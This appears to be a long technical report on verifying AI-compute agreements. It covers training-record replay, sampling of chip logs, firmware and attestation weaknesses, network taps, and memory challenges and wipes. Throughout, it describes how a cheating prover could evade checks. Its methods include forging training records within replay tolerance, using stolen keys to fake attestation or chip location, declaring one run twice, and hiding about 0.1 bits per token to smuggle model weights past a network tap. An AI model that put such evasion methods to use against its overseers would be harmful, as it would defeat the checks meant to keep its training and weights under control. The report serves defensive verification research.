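False rejections also restrict how many segments a verifier can practically check. When *OVIG* applied limits calibrated on one dataset to another, they rejected 1.1% of honest segments. If these rejections are independent, a verifier that checks 25 segments and fails the run on any rejection would fail 24% of honest runs. Calibrating for each dataset should reduce this rate, and the other transfers in the experiment rejected at most 0.1% of honest segments.

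For a million-step fine-tuning run, *OVIG* estimates that checking 5% of the segments with five independent verifiers adds 14.3% to the computation required. The estimate assumes segments of 2,000 steps and leaves out the initial calibration.

### Making replay exact

A verifier needs no error tolerance if it can repeat the trainer's computation exactly. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh did this in 2024 by training at higher precision than the final result required and recording which way the software rounded borderline values, so that another type of chip could round them the same way. Using this method, they reproduced the training of ResNet-50 and GPT-2 exactly on three models of NVIDIA GPU.

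Verde, a system the company Gensyn published in 2025, fixes the order of arithmetic operations on every chip. In 2026, Xia and colleagues reproduced fine-tuning runs bit for bit, showing that exact replay is possible for models with up to 14 billion parameters.

With exact replay, a segment fails if its declared result differs from the recomputed one by even a single bit. The third assumption then holds by definition for every segment that misstates the result of its declared computation. Making the change small or choosing its direction carefully does not help the prover. Segments corrupted by undetected hardware faults also fail, so the verifier still needs a procedure for settling disputes.

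The segments must also join up, which the SciCheck trials did not require. *OVIG* ensures this by storing each checkpoint once and using it as both the end of one segment and the start of the next. It also checks that the sequence begins with the agreed starting weights and ends with the delivered model. An exact replay scheme can use the same rule.

The resources needed for exact replay depend on the method. *OVIG* calculates that replay with recorded rounding decisions would have 4.75 times the verification overhead of its own method and need about 1,149 times as much storage and data transfer. The comparison is for fine-tuning a small part of a model, where *OVIG* stores only the weights that change but the rounding record covers the whole computation. It is of little use for judging systems that control the order of operations and need no such record.

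*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* assigns the random seeds, which fix choices such as the order of the data, and allows only a very small tolerance in the replay. Seeds do not control rounding, so the protocol also calls for high-precision arithmetic when different machines are involved. Its designers argue that this approach would expose the forgeries of Zhang and Fang and their colleagues, which relied on a wider tolerance.

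The scheme needs few checks because it only has to make cheating unprofitable, which doesn't require catching every cheater. For a run of E epochs, the verifier's share of the computing is proportional to (log E)/E, or to 1/E if provers put down a deposit about as large as their reward. Going from 100 to 1,000 epochs would cut this share by a factor of 6.7 without the deposit and 10 with it.

The proof covers provers who cheat to save compute and weigh the savings against the penalty. It does not cover a state willing to pay double to hide a forbidden run, or a prover whose gain from the trained model no deposit can offset. The paper discusses possible extensions to such attackers separately from its main guarantee.

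### Tying the record to its data

Even an exact replay does not rule out a different record that leads to the same model. A prover that trained a model on forbidden data might look for permitted data and convenient starting weights that would also produce it.

Choi and colleagues try to rule this out by making the starting weights and the order of the data depend on the data themselves. The prover computes a seed

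s = H(H(d_1) ∘ … ∘ H(d_n) ∘ r)

where H is a hash function, d_1 to d_n are the training examples, the circles mean joining the values end to end, and r is a 32-bit number that the prover may choose. A public procedure turns s into the starting weights and the data order. Changing a single bit of one example produces a completely different start and order.

The prover must therefore choose its data before it knows what the weights will be when each example is used. That blocks methods that tailor an example to push the weights in a chosen direction at a particular point in training. It would not block examples that push the weights in the same direction wherever they appear, but nobody has found a way to make those. The argument also relies on modeling the hash as a perfectly random function.

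Choi and colleagues did not run the data-tailoring attacks against this defense, so the case for it is theoretical. The method does not work for reinforcement learning or other training where the data are not known in advance.

The seed alone does not stop Fang and colleagues' forgery either, because that forgery works with any data and an ordinary random start. Choi and colleagues use a relative tolerance when they replay segments, and they add their tests for signs of recently seen data. For an example d and weights W, these tests measure memorization as

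M(d, W) = average loss on held-out data − loss on d

In an experiment with a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, this value jumped at each real checkpoint for the data in the preceding segment. It did not jump at artificial checkpoints placed between two real ones, even when the verifier tested only 1% of the data.

The verifier can also use the size of the jump to limit how much declared data the prover could have skipped. Suppose the verifier ranks held-out examples by their jumps and marks the range containing the lowest tenth. Skipped examples should behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should fall in that range. If only 2% of all declared training examples fall there, the prover skipped at most about 20% of the declared examples. Choi and colleagues tried this with 0%, 5%, 50% and 95% of a segment's data left out. Over 20 random samples, the test consistently distinguished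 complete segments from those missing as little as 5% of their data.

These experiments used known or simple forgeries. Choi and colleagues point out that a prover could restore the signs of memorization by training each artificial checkpoint further. They suggest this might cause suspiciously large weight changes, but they did not test that idea.

*OVIG* later tested its adaptive attacker against a simplified version of the memorization test, with segments of only ten steps. The attacker switched 86% of the chosen answers in Qwen3-4B, as many as with no check at all. It still trained on the declared data, so the model memorized that data as usual. Choi and colleagues had already warned that their tests would miss hidden behaviors and small changes to the weights. The result shows that memorization tests cannot replace replay against this kind of tampering, but it does not contradict their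 success in spotting checkpoints that were not produced by training.

### Proofs against a prover who knows the true record

Some attempts to forge a fully valid record have failed. Fang and colleagues looked for genuine training steps that would lead from a new random start to the stolen model. They tested every example in the training set, and none moved the weights closer to the stolen model's. Data they generated for the purpose did no better, because improving the model's performance usually conflicted with approaching those weights.

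These failures offer little reassurance about compliance, because the forger lacked the original starting weights and data order, which a prover hiding a breach would have. Fang and colleagues attribute the forger's difficulties to this missing knowledge. Choi and colleagues cite other researchers who have forged records for small networks that support false claims about the training data, and expect their seed rule to stop those forgeries.

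Their formal definition does cover a prover who holds the true data, settings, checkpoints and final weights and can use any feasible amount of computing, but they say their methods do not provably meet it. The attacker in *OVIG* can also compute the true updates and adapt to the check, but the results are experimental. Fang and colleagues concluded that it was "not currently possible" to prove proof-of-learning robust without a better theory of how neural networks train.

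Cryptographic proofs of training avoid this difficulty because they leave no tolerance to exploit. Even a prover who knows the true record has only a negligible chance of proving a false statement about a different one.

The obstacle to using such proofs is the computation they require. Zhang and colleagues considered them as a remedy in 2021 and judged the overhead overwhelming. In 2025, Chang and colleagues still described zero-knowledge versions as usable only for simple models, such as linear regression, or small datasets. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' 2026 design is meant for much larger models, but it requires so much computation that it can cover only a sample of the training steps.

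Exact replay and cryptographic proofs can therefore both guarantee that a checked segment follows from its declared inputs, even if the prover knows everything about the real run. They can't guarantee that the declared run produced the model. A prover that finds another valid route to the same weights passes every check without faking any computation. The only published obstacle to finding such a route is a rule, such as Choi and colleagues' seed rule, that nobody has proved secure for neural-network training.

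## Sampling chip logs when chips share firmware and location

Even exact replay cannot show that the declared run produced the model. Chip logs provide separate evidence, because the prover must account for the hashes that its chips stored during training. The verifier inspects only a sample of the chips.

Shavit calculated how large that sample must be by treating each inspection as an independent toss of a weighted coin. The inspections are not independent if inspectors take too many chips from one site, or if the prover compromises something all the chips share, such as firmware or signing keys.

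### How a chip keeps its log

A large network does not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a part of the weights, called a shard. In Shavit's design, the firmware has a tiny chance at every clock cycle of saving a snapshot of the chip's shard to the prover's storage. The timing must be random, because a prover who could predict a snapshot could swap in other weights just before it. The firmware either keeps the snapshot's hash in memory that only it can write to, or signs the hash with the chip's private key and sends it to a server the verifier trusts.

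An inspector first checks that the chip's serial number matches the one drawn, then reads the hashes and looks for signs of tampering with the logging. The inspection can take place in the data center or at a neutral site to which the prover ships the chip.

The guarantee covers only chips that run the logging firmware. Shavit expects some chips to be exempt, because AI chips also do other work, such as climate modeling, and the firmware can't easily distinguish that work from AI training. A prover could train on exempt chips without leaving any log.

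### Deriving the sample size

Suppose the prover owns C chips, each performing up to a operations per day. A forbidden run needs H operations and lasts T days, so it occupies at least H/(aT) chips. A randomly drawn chip therefore belongs to the run with probability at least H/(aTC).

The chip must also have taken a snapshot during the run. If snapshots occur at random, f times a day on average, a chip takes at least one in T_m days with probability 1 − e^(−f·T_m). Each inspection therefore exposes the run with probability

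q = H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·T_m))

The verifier inspects s chips every T_m days, which adds up to s·T/T_m inspections over the run. The prover escapes all of them with probability (1 − q)^(s·T/T_m). To catch it with probability p, the verifier needs

s ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q) × T_m/T

Shavit applies this to a run the size of PaLM, a Google language model that took about 2.56 × 10^24 operations to train. The calculation goes as follows:

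1. At its maximum rated speed, an NVIDIA H100 chip performs about 8.64 × 10^19 operations a day. The run needs about 29,600 chip-days, or 82 chips for a year.
2. If the prover owns 100,000 chips, the run occupies about 0.081% of them.
3. With one snapshot every ten days on average and inspections every 30 days, a chip has a 95% chance of holding a snapshot. This gives a q of about 0.077%.
4. For a 90% chance of detection, the verifier needs log(0.1)/log(1 − 0.00077), or about 2,980 inspections a year. That is about 245 a month.

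Larger runs occupy more chips, so they are easier to find. The table gives Shavit's figures for a prover with 100,000 chips. The last two rows are projections for models that would follow the training recipe of DeepMind's Chinchilla model.

| Run | H100 chips needed for a one-year run | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 10 | 24,300 |
| PaLM | 82 | 2,980 |
| Chinchilla-style, 280 billion parameters | 314 | 771 |
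| Chinchilla-style, 1 trillion parameters | 4,030 | 60 |

Real training runs chips below their maximum speed, so a prover would need more chips than this and would be easier to catch. But snapshots from the permitted part of a run don't prove a violation, because the prover could have stopped there. If a rule caps training at H operations, Shavit's guarantee of detection covers only runs of at least 2H, and the formula describes the second half of such a run.

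The number of inspections needed grows in proportion to the stock of chips. Shavit estimates that finding a run of about 10^25 operations among ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 inspections a year. This would require about 232 inspectors if each checked 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had 280 inspectors in 2021.

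### Fewer chips for longer, or more chips for less time

A prover might try to hide by training on fewer chips. If it uses a tenth as many, each draw is a tenth as likely to hit one, but the run lasts ten times as long and faces ten times as many draws. With b for the original share of chips in the run and n for the number of inspections over its original length, a run stretched by a factor of k is caught with probability

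1 − (1 − b/k)^(k·n)

Here Shavit assumes that every sampled chip contains a snapshot. A 90% chance of detection fell by less than 5% even when runs were stretched a hundredfold. If the prover trained the PaLM-sized model on eight chips for ten years, the chance of detection would fall from 90% to 89.99%.

Spreading a training run over more chips for less time lets many of them finish their share of the work without taking a snapshot. But the total chip-time stays the same, so the expected number of snapshots does too, and they are spread over more chips. Shavit proves that this never lowers the chance of detection. For example, the PaLM-sized run could occupy about 1,000 chips for 30 days or about 30,000 chips for one day. If the verifier inspects 245 of the 100,000 chips, it catches the first version about 90% of the time and the second 99.9% of the time.

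### Drawing all the chips from one site

Both results assume that every draw can select any chip the prover owns. Inspectors who have to travel may prefer to choose one data center and check many chips there.

Suppose a prover has 20 sites with equal numbers of chips and uses every chip at one site for a forbidden run, leaving an incriminating log on each. A single randomly drawn chip then has a 5% chance of exposing the run. If inspectors draw 100 chips at random across all sites, they catch the prover with probability 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. If they instead draw all 100 chips from one randomly chosen site, the probability is only 5%, because all 100 checks fail whenever that site is innocent.

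| Sites visited | Chips checked at each | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5% |
| 5 | 20 | 25% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 5 | 100% |

The same thing can happen in Shavit's PaLM example. Suppose the 100,000 chips are spread equally over 20 sites and all 82 guilty chips are at one site. If inspectors make their 245 monthly checks at one randomly chosen site each month, the chance of catching the run within a year falls from 90% to about 45%.

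Choosing from all the sites each month keeps the prover from knowing which ones are safe for the time being. Inspectors would be more likely to reach the guilty site if they visited every site once before repeating any, but the prover could then rule out a visit to the sites already inspected.

### Stratifying the draw

The verifier can do better by dividing the chips into groups, or strata, and drawing a fixed number from each. In the example with 20 equal sites, sampling five chips per site makes detection certain, and even one per site would be enough, because every chip at the guilty site holds an incriminating log.

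A more careful prover would use only some of the chips at a site. If it uses 20% of them, which is 1% of its whole stock, five checks per site catch it 67% of the time, compared with 63% for a hundred checks drawn from the whole stock without regard to site. If the prover instead uses 1% of the chips at every site, both methods catch it 63% of the time.

An even spread is the prover's best response to a stratified draw. If r_1 to r_20 are the guilty shares at the sites and r is their average, then

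(1 − r_1) × (1 − r_2) × … × (1 − r_20) ≤ (1 − r)^20

because the geometric mean of a set of numbers cannot exceed their ordinary average. Raising both sides to the power of five gives the chances of escape for five checks per site and for 100 unrestricted checks. The stratified draw is therefore at least as good wherever the prover puts the guilty chips, as long as the sample is a small part of each site's stock.

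If the sites differ in size, the verifier should allocate checks in proportion to the number of chips at each site. With 245 checks for 100,000 chips, each site would get one check for about every 400 chips. Rounding down would leave sites with fewer than 400 chips permanently unchecked, so the verifier should group small sites together and sample from the group.

Ownership can cause the same problem as location. Shavit warns that a government could make several firms each contribute a few chips to one run, so that an audit of any single firm would probably miss it. The remedy is to treat all the firms as one prover and sample from their combined stock of chips.

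Checking every site each month requires a lot of travel. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes having owners send chips to inspectors instead. The US agency that enforces export controls would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby embassy or similar office. The aim is to confirm that the chips have not left their authorized country, but an inspector could also read their logs.

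Avellar and Grunewald expect calling in chips to cause little disruption, because data centers already replace faulty ones. One supercomputing center replaced about 0.45% of its chips each year. The PaLM example would require calling in about 3% a year, more than six times that rate. Finding the trillion-parameter run would require only 0.06%.

### Replicas and missing chips

Random sampling depends on an accurate list of chips and on inspectors being able to confirm that they received the chip they asked for. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men helped smuggle servers to China and staged non-working replicas, with copied labels and serial-number stickers, for inspectors to find. An inspector who checked only the stickers would have accepted every replica, so a larger sample would not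 have helped.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing that the equipment works and examining the labels for tampering. A stronger check is to switch on the chip and verify its identity cryptographically.

Chips missing from the list are harder to deal with. The IAEA's early inspections focused on facilities and mainly confirmed what states had declared, which Avellar and Grunewald say contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. More inspections of the same kind would not have fixed this. Shavit proposes tracking AI chips from the few factories that make them.

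### One firmware and one set of keys

Even a perfectly spread sample won't catch cheating if the chips used to cheat hold false logs. Chips of the same type generally run the same firmware, so a method of falsifying one log may work on all of them. If it does, inspectors learn no more from 3,000 falsified logs than from one.

For example, chips may accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, but the manufacturer may have signed earlier versions that keep no log. If the chips still accept those versions, the prover can run one on every chip and install the logging version shortly before an inspection. Shavit therefore wants chips to refuse old versions and to prove remotely, well before any inspection, that they have been updated. A manufacturer colluding with the prover could also sign firmware with a hidden way to turn off logging. Looking for physical damage would not reveal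 this, since nobody would have altered the chip after it left the factory.

Attestation lets a chip prove which software it is running by signing a report with a secret key. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the H100's manufacturer fuses keys into the chip, the chip checks the firmware's signature at startup, and a protected part of the server's main processor verifies the chip's reports. The paper concludes that the technology needs more research before regulators could rely on it for AI chips.

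Many devices can depend on the same source of trust. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the certificates of its external security chips all trace back to an NVIDIA root certificate, and NVIDIA does not support certificates from anyone else.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker could use a key stolen from one fully trusted server to sign false reports for others, and that AI workloads could then pass NVIDIA's attestation while running without its protections. The Hacker News (2025) reported that two related findings had appeared weeks earlier.

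The stolen keys belonged to server processors, not AI chips, but AI chip attestation can depend on those processors. Intel (2025) considers physical attacks of this kind outside the scope of its protections. This is reasonable if customers trust whoever runs the data center, but in an inspection the prover runs it and has physical access to every machine.

A stolen key can also defeat location checks. One way to locate a chip is to measure how quickly it answers messages from servers at known places. The chip signs its answers, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that anyone who extracted its key could fake its location. If the chip uses the same key for its logs, its location reports can't independently confirm them.

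### Weaknesses in shared cryptography

Devices from different manufacturers may still use the same cryptographic methods. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that each had, while testing unreleased AI models, discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that secure the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so replacing chips or fixing bugs would not remove them.

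The statement does not name the affected methods, and the companies are withholding the details, so it provides no evidence that anyone can forge chip logs, firmware signatures or the hashes that fix a training record. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. However, the US National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*.

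Buying devices from several manufacturers does not protect a verifier against a weakness in a method that all the devices use. The verifier should record which methods each device depends on and move to the newer standards where possible. This may be difficult for chips with keys fused in at manufacture.

### What physical inspection can restore

To guard against falsified logs, Shavit proposes inspecting the sampled chips for tampering. Most physical attacks damage a chip in ways that are very hard to hide, especially if it has tamper-evident packaging. If the prover must damage every chip whose log it wants to falsify, each sampled chip again offers a separate chance of detection.

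The 2025 findings weaken this argument because they show that one compromised machine could be used to vouch for others. If only one machine among 100,000 shows signs of tampering, 2,980 random inspections have about a 3% chance of finding it. Physical inspection also can't detect the theft of a manufacturer's signing key, because the theft leaves no marks on the prover's chips.

Cankaya doubts that any after-the-fact check will soon be guaranteed to detect tampering by a highly capable state, and so wants cameras, sensors or guards to watch the equipment continuously. If people from several countries guard a site, the prover has to deceive or recruit all of them. Continuous monitoring also makes tampering between inspections riskier, because inspectors no longer have to rely on finding traces of it later.

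### Monitoring devices outside the chip

A device outside the chips can collect evidence without using their firmware or keys. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a design for one that sits on the cables between a data center and the outside world. The device hashes all the traffic. The verifier later picks a random sample of the hashes and asks to examine the data behind them in a secure facility.

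Neither side has to trust the other's processors. The verifier's processor computes the hashes and sends them over an optical fiber. A glass splitter divides the light between two fibers, giving the prover a copy. The prover can then recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else has left the building. Both sides can inspect the splitter because it contains no electronics that could hide a malicious program.

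This avoids the difficult task of producing one chip that rival states would both trust. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ways to protect chips during design and manufacture and found that none was sufficient on its own.

Cankaya proposes building each tap from several simple devices with different supply chains. All of them hash the same traffic, and any disagreement triggers an investigation. To avoid detection, a prover who compromised one device would have to make the others produce the same false hash. However, Ilhan and colleagues describe the chip supply chain as highly concentrated, so devices sold by different companies may still depend on the same factory or supplier.

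The tap also has a shared weakness. Cankaya and colleagues use the usual formula to calculate that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding false records if 0.1% of all records are false. This assumes that a false record fails when the verifier checks it. But if the verifier allows for small rounding differences when replaying a language model's output, the prover can hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token (a word or part of a word) and pass every check.

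The researchers estimate that this would carry 40 megabits per second in a cluster of 200,000 chips running at full capacity, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exact replay would close the gap, as it does for training segments.

A tap at the boundary also can't monitor training inside the data center. It makes it harder to remove the resulting model unnoticed, but a prover could still use the model there. Taps between servers, such as those in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' protocol, would monitor more of the training.

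### Comparing evidence from different layers

Chip logs and outside devices are most useful when the prover's declared record has to match the data from both. Suppose the prover claims that a group of chips was answering customers' questions when it was actually training a forbidden model. False chip logs could support the claim, but if it were true, network taps should have recorded the customers' traffic, and replaying those requests should reproduce the answers. The verifier can also use power meters to check whether the declared work accounts for the electricity used.

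Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: features built into chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The table compares some of these sources with chip logs. The last column is an inference from how each source works, and no experiment has tested it.

| Evidence | What it depends on | What could make it fail along with the chip logs |
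|---|---|---|
| Location reports signed by chips | The chips' secret keys | Theft of a key used for both |
| Physical inspection of sampled chips | A complete list of chips and visible signs of tampering | Chips missing from the list |
| Network taps | Separate devices, hashing and guarded cables | A weakness in a hash function used by both |
| Power meters | Accurate sensors and estimates of normal power use | Collusion by the staff who guard both |
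| Whistleblowers and interviews | Staff who know about the cheating and will report it | A small, loyal group that controls both the chips and the information |

Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent", based on a review of earlier research, 18 interviews with experts, and their own analysis. They have not measured how often the layers fail together. They expect that provers will probably be able to get around the chip-based layers and outside devices until substantial further research is done. Cankaya and colleagues likewise say their gateway still needs testing.

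The monitoring layers should fail somewhat independently, because a stolen chip key does not alter a power meter's readings and a faulty meter does not produce a false chip log. But a prover can choose when to cheat. Cankaya points out that it could rehearse on replicas of the monitoring equipment and attack the real system only with methods that had worked reliably. Having to defeat every layer at once still makes cheating harder, but low failure rates in ordinary operation would be weak evidence about the risk from a prover that waited until it could defeat them all.

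Doubts about the equipment could also undermine an agreement before anyone cheats. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that states may stop relying on chip monitoring if they think it likely enough that a rival can subvert it. They could then demand full access to everything the chips run. As a last resort, states could switch off or disconnect their chips and let the rival's inspectors confirm it, but they would lose the economic benefits of using them.

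## Preventing one piece of work from answering several checks

Suppose a prover owns 10,000 chips and must account for all of them. For 30 days it trains a permitted model on 5,000 chips and a forbidden model on the other 5,000. It then declares the permitted run as the work of all 10,000. Every segment the verifier draws replays correctly because the training it describes took place. Even replaying the entire record would not expose the prover, because replay checks only that a computation is right, not where, when or how often the prover carried it out.

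The prover has no forged segments to hide within the tolerance. Its power readings also match its declaration, because all 10,000 chips are running. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) examines how well a trusted meter can limit hidden computing, but it has to assume that the declared computation really ran, which a meter can't confirm by itself.

### Declaring more work than the chips did

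Baker and colleagues call this kind of cheating "inflated compute use" and describe several forms of it. A prover can declare more runs of a workload than it performed, submit code that contains useless computations and skip them, or declare that a model produced outputs that the prover predicted with a method that uses less compute.

The usual defense is to compare the declared work with what the chips could have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the goal as a registry of chip activity that leaves too few chip-hours for a violation. Baker and colleagues estimate the chip-hours that a declared run accounts for as

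declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization)

where utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. In the example, the permitted run used 5,000 chips for 720 hours, or 3.6 million chip-hours. If its chips reached 40% of their peak speed and the verifier assumes 40%, the run accounts for only half of the 7.2 million chip-hours available. To explain the other half, the prover would have to claim that all its chips ran at 20%.

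That claim could be true of an honest but inefficient developer. Utilization varies from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier assume the best utilization achievable in practice and help honest provers reach it. A cheater can exploit an estimate that is too low. If the verifier assumes 40% and the prover secretly achieves 50%, a fifth of the chips are free for other work.

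A better plan for the prover is to declare the permitted run twice, as two separate runs on 5,000 chips each, both with ordinary utilization. Baker and colleagues would therefore search for duplicate and near-duplicate declarations. Comparing hashes of the weights is not enough, because the neurons in a hidden layer have no natural order and the prover can renumber them throughout the record. The weights then look completely different, but each update still follows from the previous one, apart from small rounding differences. Comparing the two models' answers would expose this copy, since both models compute the same function.

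Baker and colleagues consider useless code the hardest of the three forms of inflation to counter. They suggest having a compiler or an AI model look for computations that have no effect. If the prover could predict outputs with little computation, they would also require it to reproduce the network's intermediate values.

### Why more checks may not make cheating more expensive

Suppose cheating requires a one-off preparation that costs F, and that answering each check costs the cheater a further c, beyond what an honest prover would pay. Passing k checks then costs

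F + kc

The table shows the total for an illustrative preparation cost of $10 million.

| Checks | Total if c = 0 | Total if c = 1% of F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $10.1 million |
| 10 | $10 million | $11 million |
| 100 | $10 million | $20 million |
| 1,000 | $10 million | $110 million |

If the prover expects to gain $15 million by cheating and each check costs $100,000 to answer, more than 50 checks make cheating unprofitable. If checks cost nothing to answer, adding more of them never makes cheating unprofitable.

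In the example of the 10,000 chips, c is close to zero because the prover answers each check by retrieving a segment it has already stored. F may also be small if the prover wanted the permitted model anyway. The verifier has to design checks that force the prover to do new work, or to own more equipment, for each check.

### Tying a record to a run, a chip and a time

To stop one run from passing as two, the verifier can issue a different number for each declared run before it starts. Under Choi and colleagues' rule, a seed fixes the run's starting weights and data order. If the seed also depended on the verifier's number, two runs on the same data would have to start differently. A renumbered copy would fail because its starting weights would not match its seed.

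Tying work to a particular chip is harder. In a common arrangement called data parallelism, many chips hold identical weights and each processes its own share of the batch, so a hash of the weights cannot show that a particular chip did its share. The log would have to include something that differs between chips, such as the gradient each one computes before the chips combine them. Cankaya would instead record network traffic in enough detail to attribute every pass of data through a model to particular hardware and a particular time.

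To establish when the work was done, Baker and colleagues suggest making it depend on a value that the verifier supplies, which shows that the prover did the work after receiving the value. Frequent reports of intermediate results show that the work was done by a certain time. For example, the verifier could publish a random value at noon that determines the order of the next hour's data, and the prover could commit to the resulting checkpoint at one o'clock. The prover could not prepare the work earlier, so it would have to do it within that hour. If half its chips were busy elsewhere, it could complete only half of what it declared.

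Electrical measurements might also tie activity to a particular chip and time without relying on the chip's own log. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares the current a GPU draws with reference recordings of the declared work. The pattern for generating text stayed stable over five days. Every undeclared run scored above the alarm threshold, but so did some of the declared work. Declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while undeclared work, including training, scored between 0.66 and 0.71.

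These signatures distinguish kinds of work, such as training and text generation. The verifier in the example needs to tell a permitted training run from a forbidden one of similar design, and the signatures would probably not be enough for that. Baker and colleagues also warn that a prover might run a workload in fewer chip-hours while preserving its physical signature.

### Precedents in data storage and nuclear inspections

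Storage networks face a similar problem when they pay a provider to keep several copies of a file. A dishonest provider can keep one copy and collect payment for ten. If the network asks for a random block from each copy, the provider can read all ten answers from the one it kept. Asking for more blocks does not help, because c is almost zero.

A proof of replication, the method used by the storage network Filecoin, makes the copies different. The provider has to encode each copy with a different identifier, using a deliberately slow process. It must then produce randomly chosen pieces of the encoded copies in less time than the encoding takes. A provider that kept only the original file could not recreate the missing copies in time, so it has to use the storage space it is paid for. The proof does not show that the copies are in different buildings.

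Nuclear inspectors call a physical version of this trick "borrowing". Suppose two facilities each declare 100 containers of nuclear material, but the operator has diverted ten from the first. Inspectors will visit the first on Monday and the second on Thursday. The operator moves ten containers from the second facility to the first before Monday, then moves them back before Thursday. Both facilities pass, even if the inspectors measure every container.

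The International Atomic Energy Agency addresses this with simultaneous inspections, in which inspectors visit both facilities at the same time, or close enough together that the operator cannot move material between them. The ten-container shortage must then show up at one facility or the other.

Simultaneous inspections raise the cost of cheating. Suppose a prover needs $10 million of equipment to make one site look compliant and can move it to another site for $100,000. Passing 20 inspections one after another costs about $12 million. If all 20 take place at once, the prover needs 20 sets of equipment, which cost $200 million.

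Data moves much faster than nuclear material. A 400-gigabit-per-second link can transfer a one-terabyte model in about 20 seconds, so inspecting two data centers on the same day would not prevent borrowing. The verifier needs either very short deadlines or a way to occupy both sites' memory at the same time.

### Timed questions about a machine's memory

A memory challenge is a timed question about the data a machine holds. In the example, the verifier could ask all 10,000 chips at once for random pieces of the declared model's weights. A chip that held only the forbidden model would have to fetch its answer from another machine.

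According to figures Cankaya collected, a server takes about 70 to 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to read its own memory and about 1,000 to 2,000 to fetch data from another server. On a carefully tuned connection, random timing variation adds tens to low hundreds of nanoseconds, so the difference should be measurable. But Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a device on the network can tell two servers' memories apart this way. Most earlier methods needed a measuring device very close to the memory.

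Even with perfect timing, a chip could keep the declared weights beside the forbidden ones and answer promptly. The verifier therefore has to leave no room for anything else. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, propose placing a large block of random data in a GPU's memory and testing at random moments whether it is still there. Each test proceeds as follows:

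1. The verifier waits for a random time, up to two minutes in their experiments, and then sends fresh random numbers.
2. The GPU uses these numbers in a calculation that reads the stored block in an unpredictable order.
3. The GPU returns a hash of the results, and the verifier checks both the hash and the response time.

The prover cannot calculate the answer in advance because it does not know the random numbers. If it has moved the block elsewhere to make room for other work, reading the block over a slower connection should delay the answer.

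Monfared and colleagues add a fingerprint based on how a GPU rounds numbers. It identifies the model of GPU but not the individual chip, so one GPU can still answer for another of the same model. They accept this because they aim to stop other kinds of hardware from answering. The fingerprint is not enough for a verifier who wants to count chips, because an idle GPU could answer for several busy ones in turn.

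Monfared and colleagues also tested whether a busy GPU takes longer to solve puzzles. They ran hash puzzles on an NVIDIA T4 while it was running a language model. The puzzles took longer with a model that used about 2 GB of memory, and longer still with one that used about 9 GB.

The verifier can conclude little from a single slow answer, however, because the GPU finds each solution by trial and error. The solving times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its average, so the verifier would need about 100 solutions to estimate the average to within 10%. The researchers present their measurements as indicators of use and don't claim that they would withstand a determined cheater.

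### How a memory wipe works

A memory wipe makes the prover overwrite nearly everything stored on a machine. A hidden training run there loses its weights and optimizer state unless the prover has saved them elsewhere. The wipe does not reveal what the machine was doing.

samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes first tests by the engineering firm Amodo Design. The verifier sends a random seed, and the prover uses it to fill memory with calculated values called labels. The label for location n is

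L(n) = H(n ∘ L(p_1) ∘ … ∘ L(p_k))

where H is a hash function, p_1 to p_k are earlier locations, and the circles mean joining the values end to end. A label therefore cannot exist until the prover has calculated the earlier ones it depends on. Once the memory is full, the verifier asks for labels from random locations and sets a deadline for each answer.

A cheater might discard some labels to make room for a hidden model and recalculate them on request. To prevent this, recalculating a label must take more hashes than the cheater can compute before the deadline. In the tests, the server's main processor computed 40.9 million hashes a second, or 40,900 within the assumed deadline of one millisecond. The engineers therefore chose labels that take at least 65,536 hashes to recalculate, which would take that processor about 1.6 milliseconds. A cheater with hardware that hashes more than 1.6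 times as fast could still recalculate a label in time, so the verifier needs a reliable estimate of the fastest hardware available.

The engineers first built the system on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, where it wiped more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of memory and all of an attached drive. They then worked with a server containing NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The table includes their estimates for a compute tray (one server unit in a rack) of NVIDIA's larger GB200 system.

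| What the prover fills | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 130 GiB of memory, as one large set of labels | 61 hours | Calculated from the measured hashing speed |
| All the memory of a GB200 tray except its drives, in many small sets | 43 minutes | Scaled up from the H200 tests |
| A 1 TB solid-state drive | 1 hour 35 minutes | Measured |
| A GB200 system with 15 TB of drives | More than 24 hours | Scaled up from the drive test |

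Large sets of labels are slow to produce because the prover has to calculate about 2,000 intermediate labels for each one it keeps. Smaller sets need fewer, and the server can calculate many of them in parallel.

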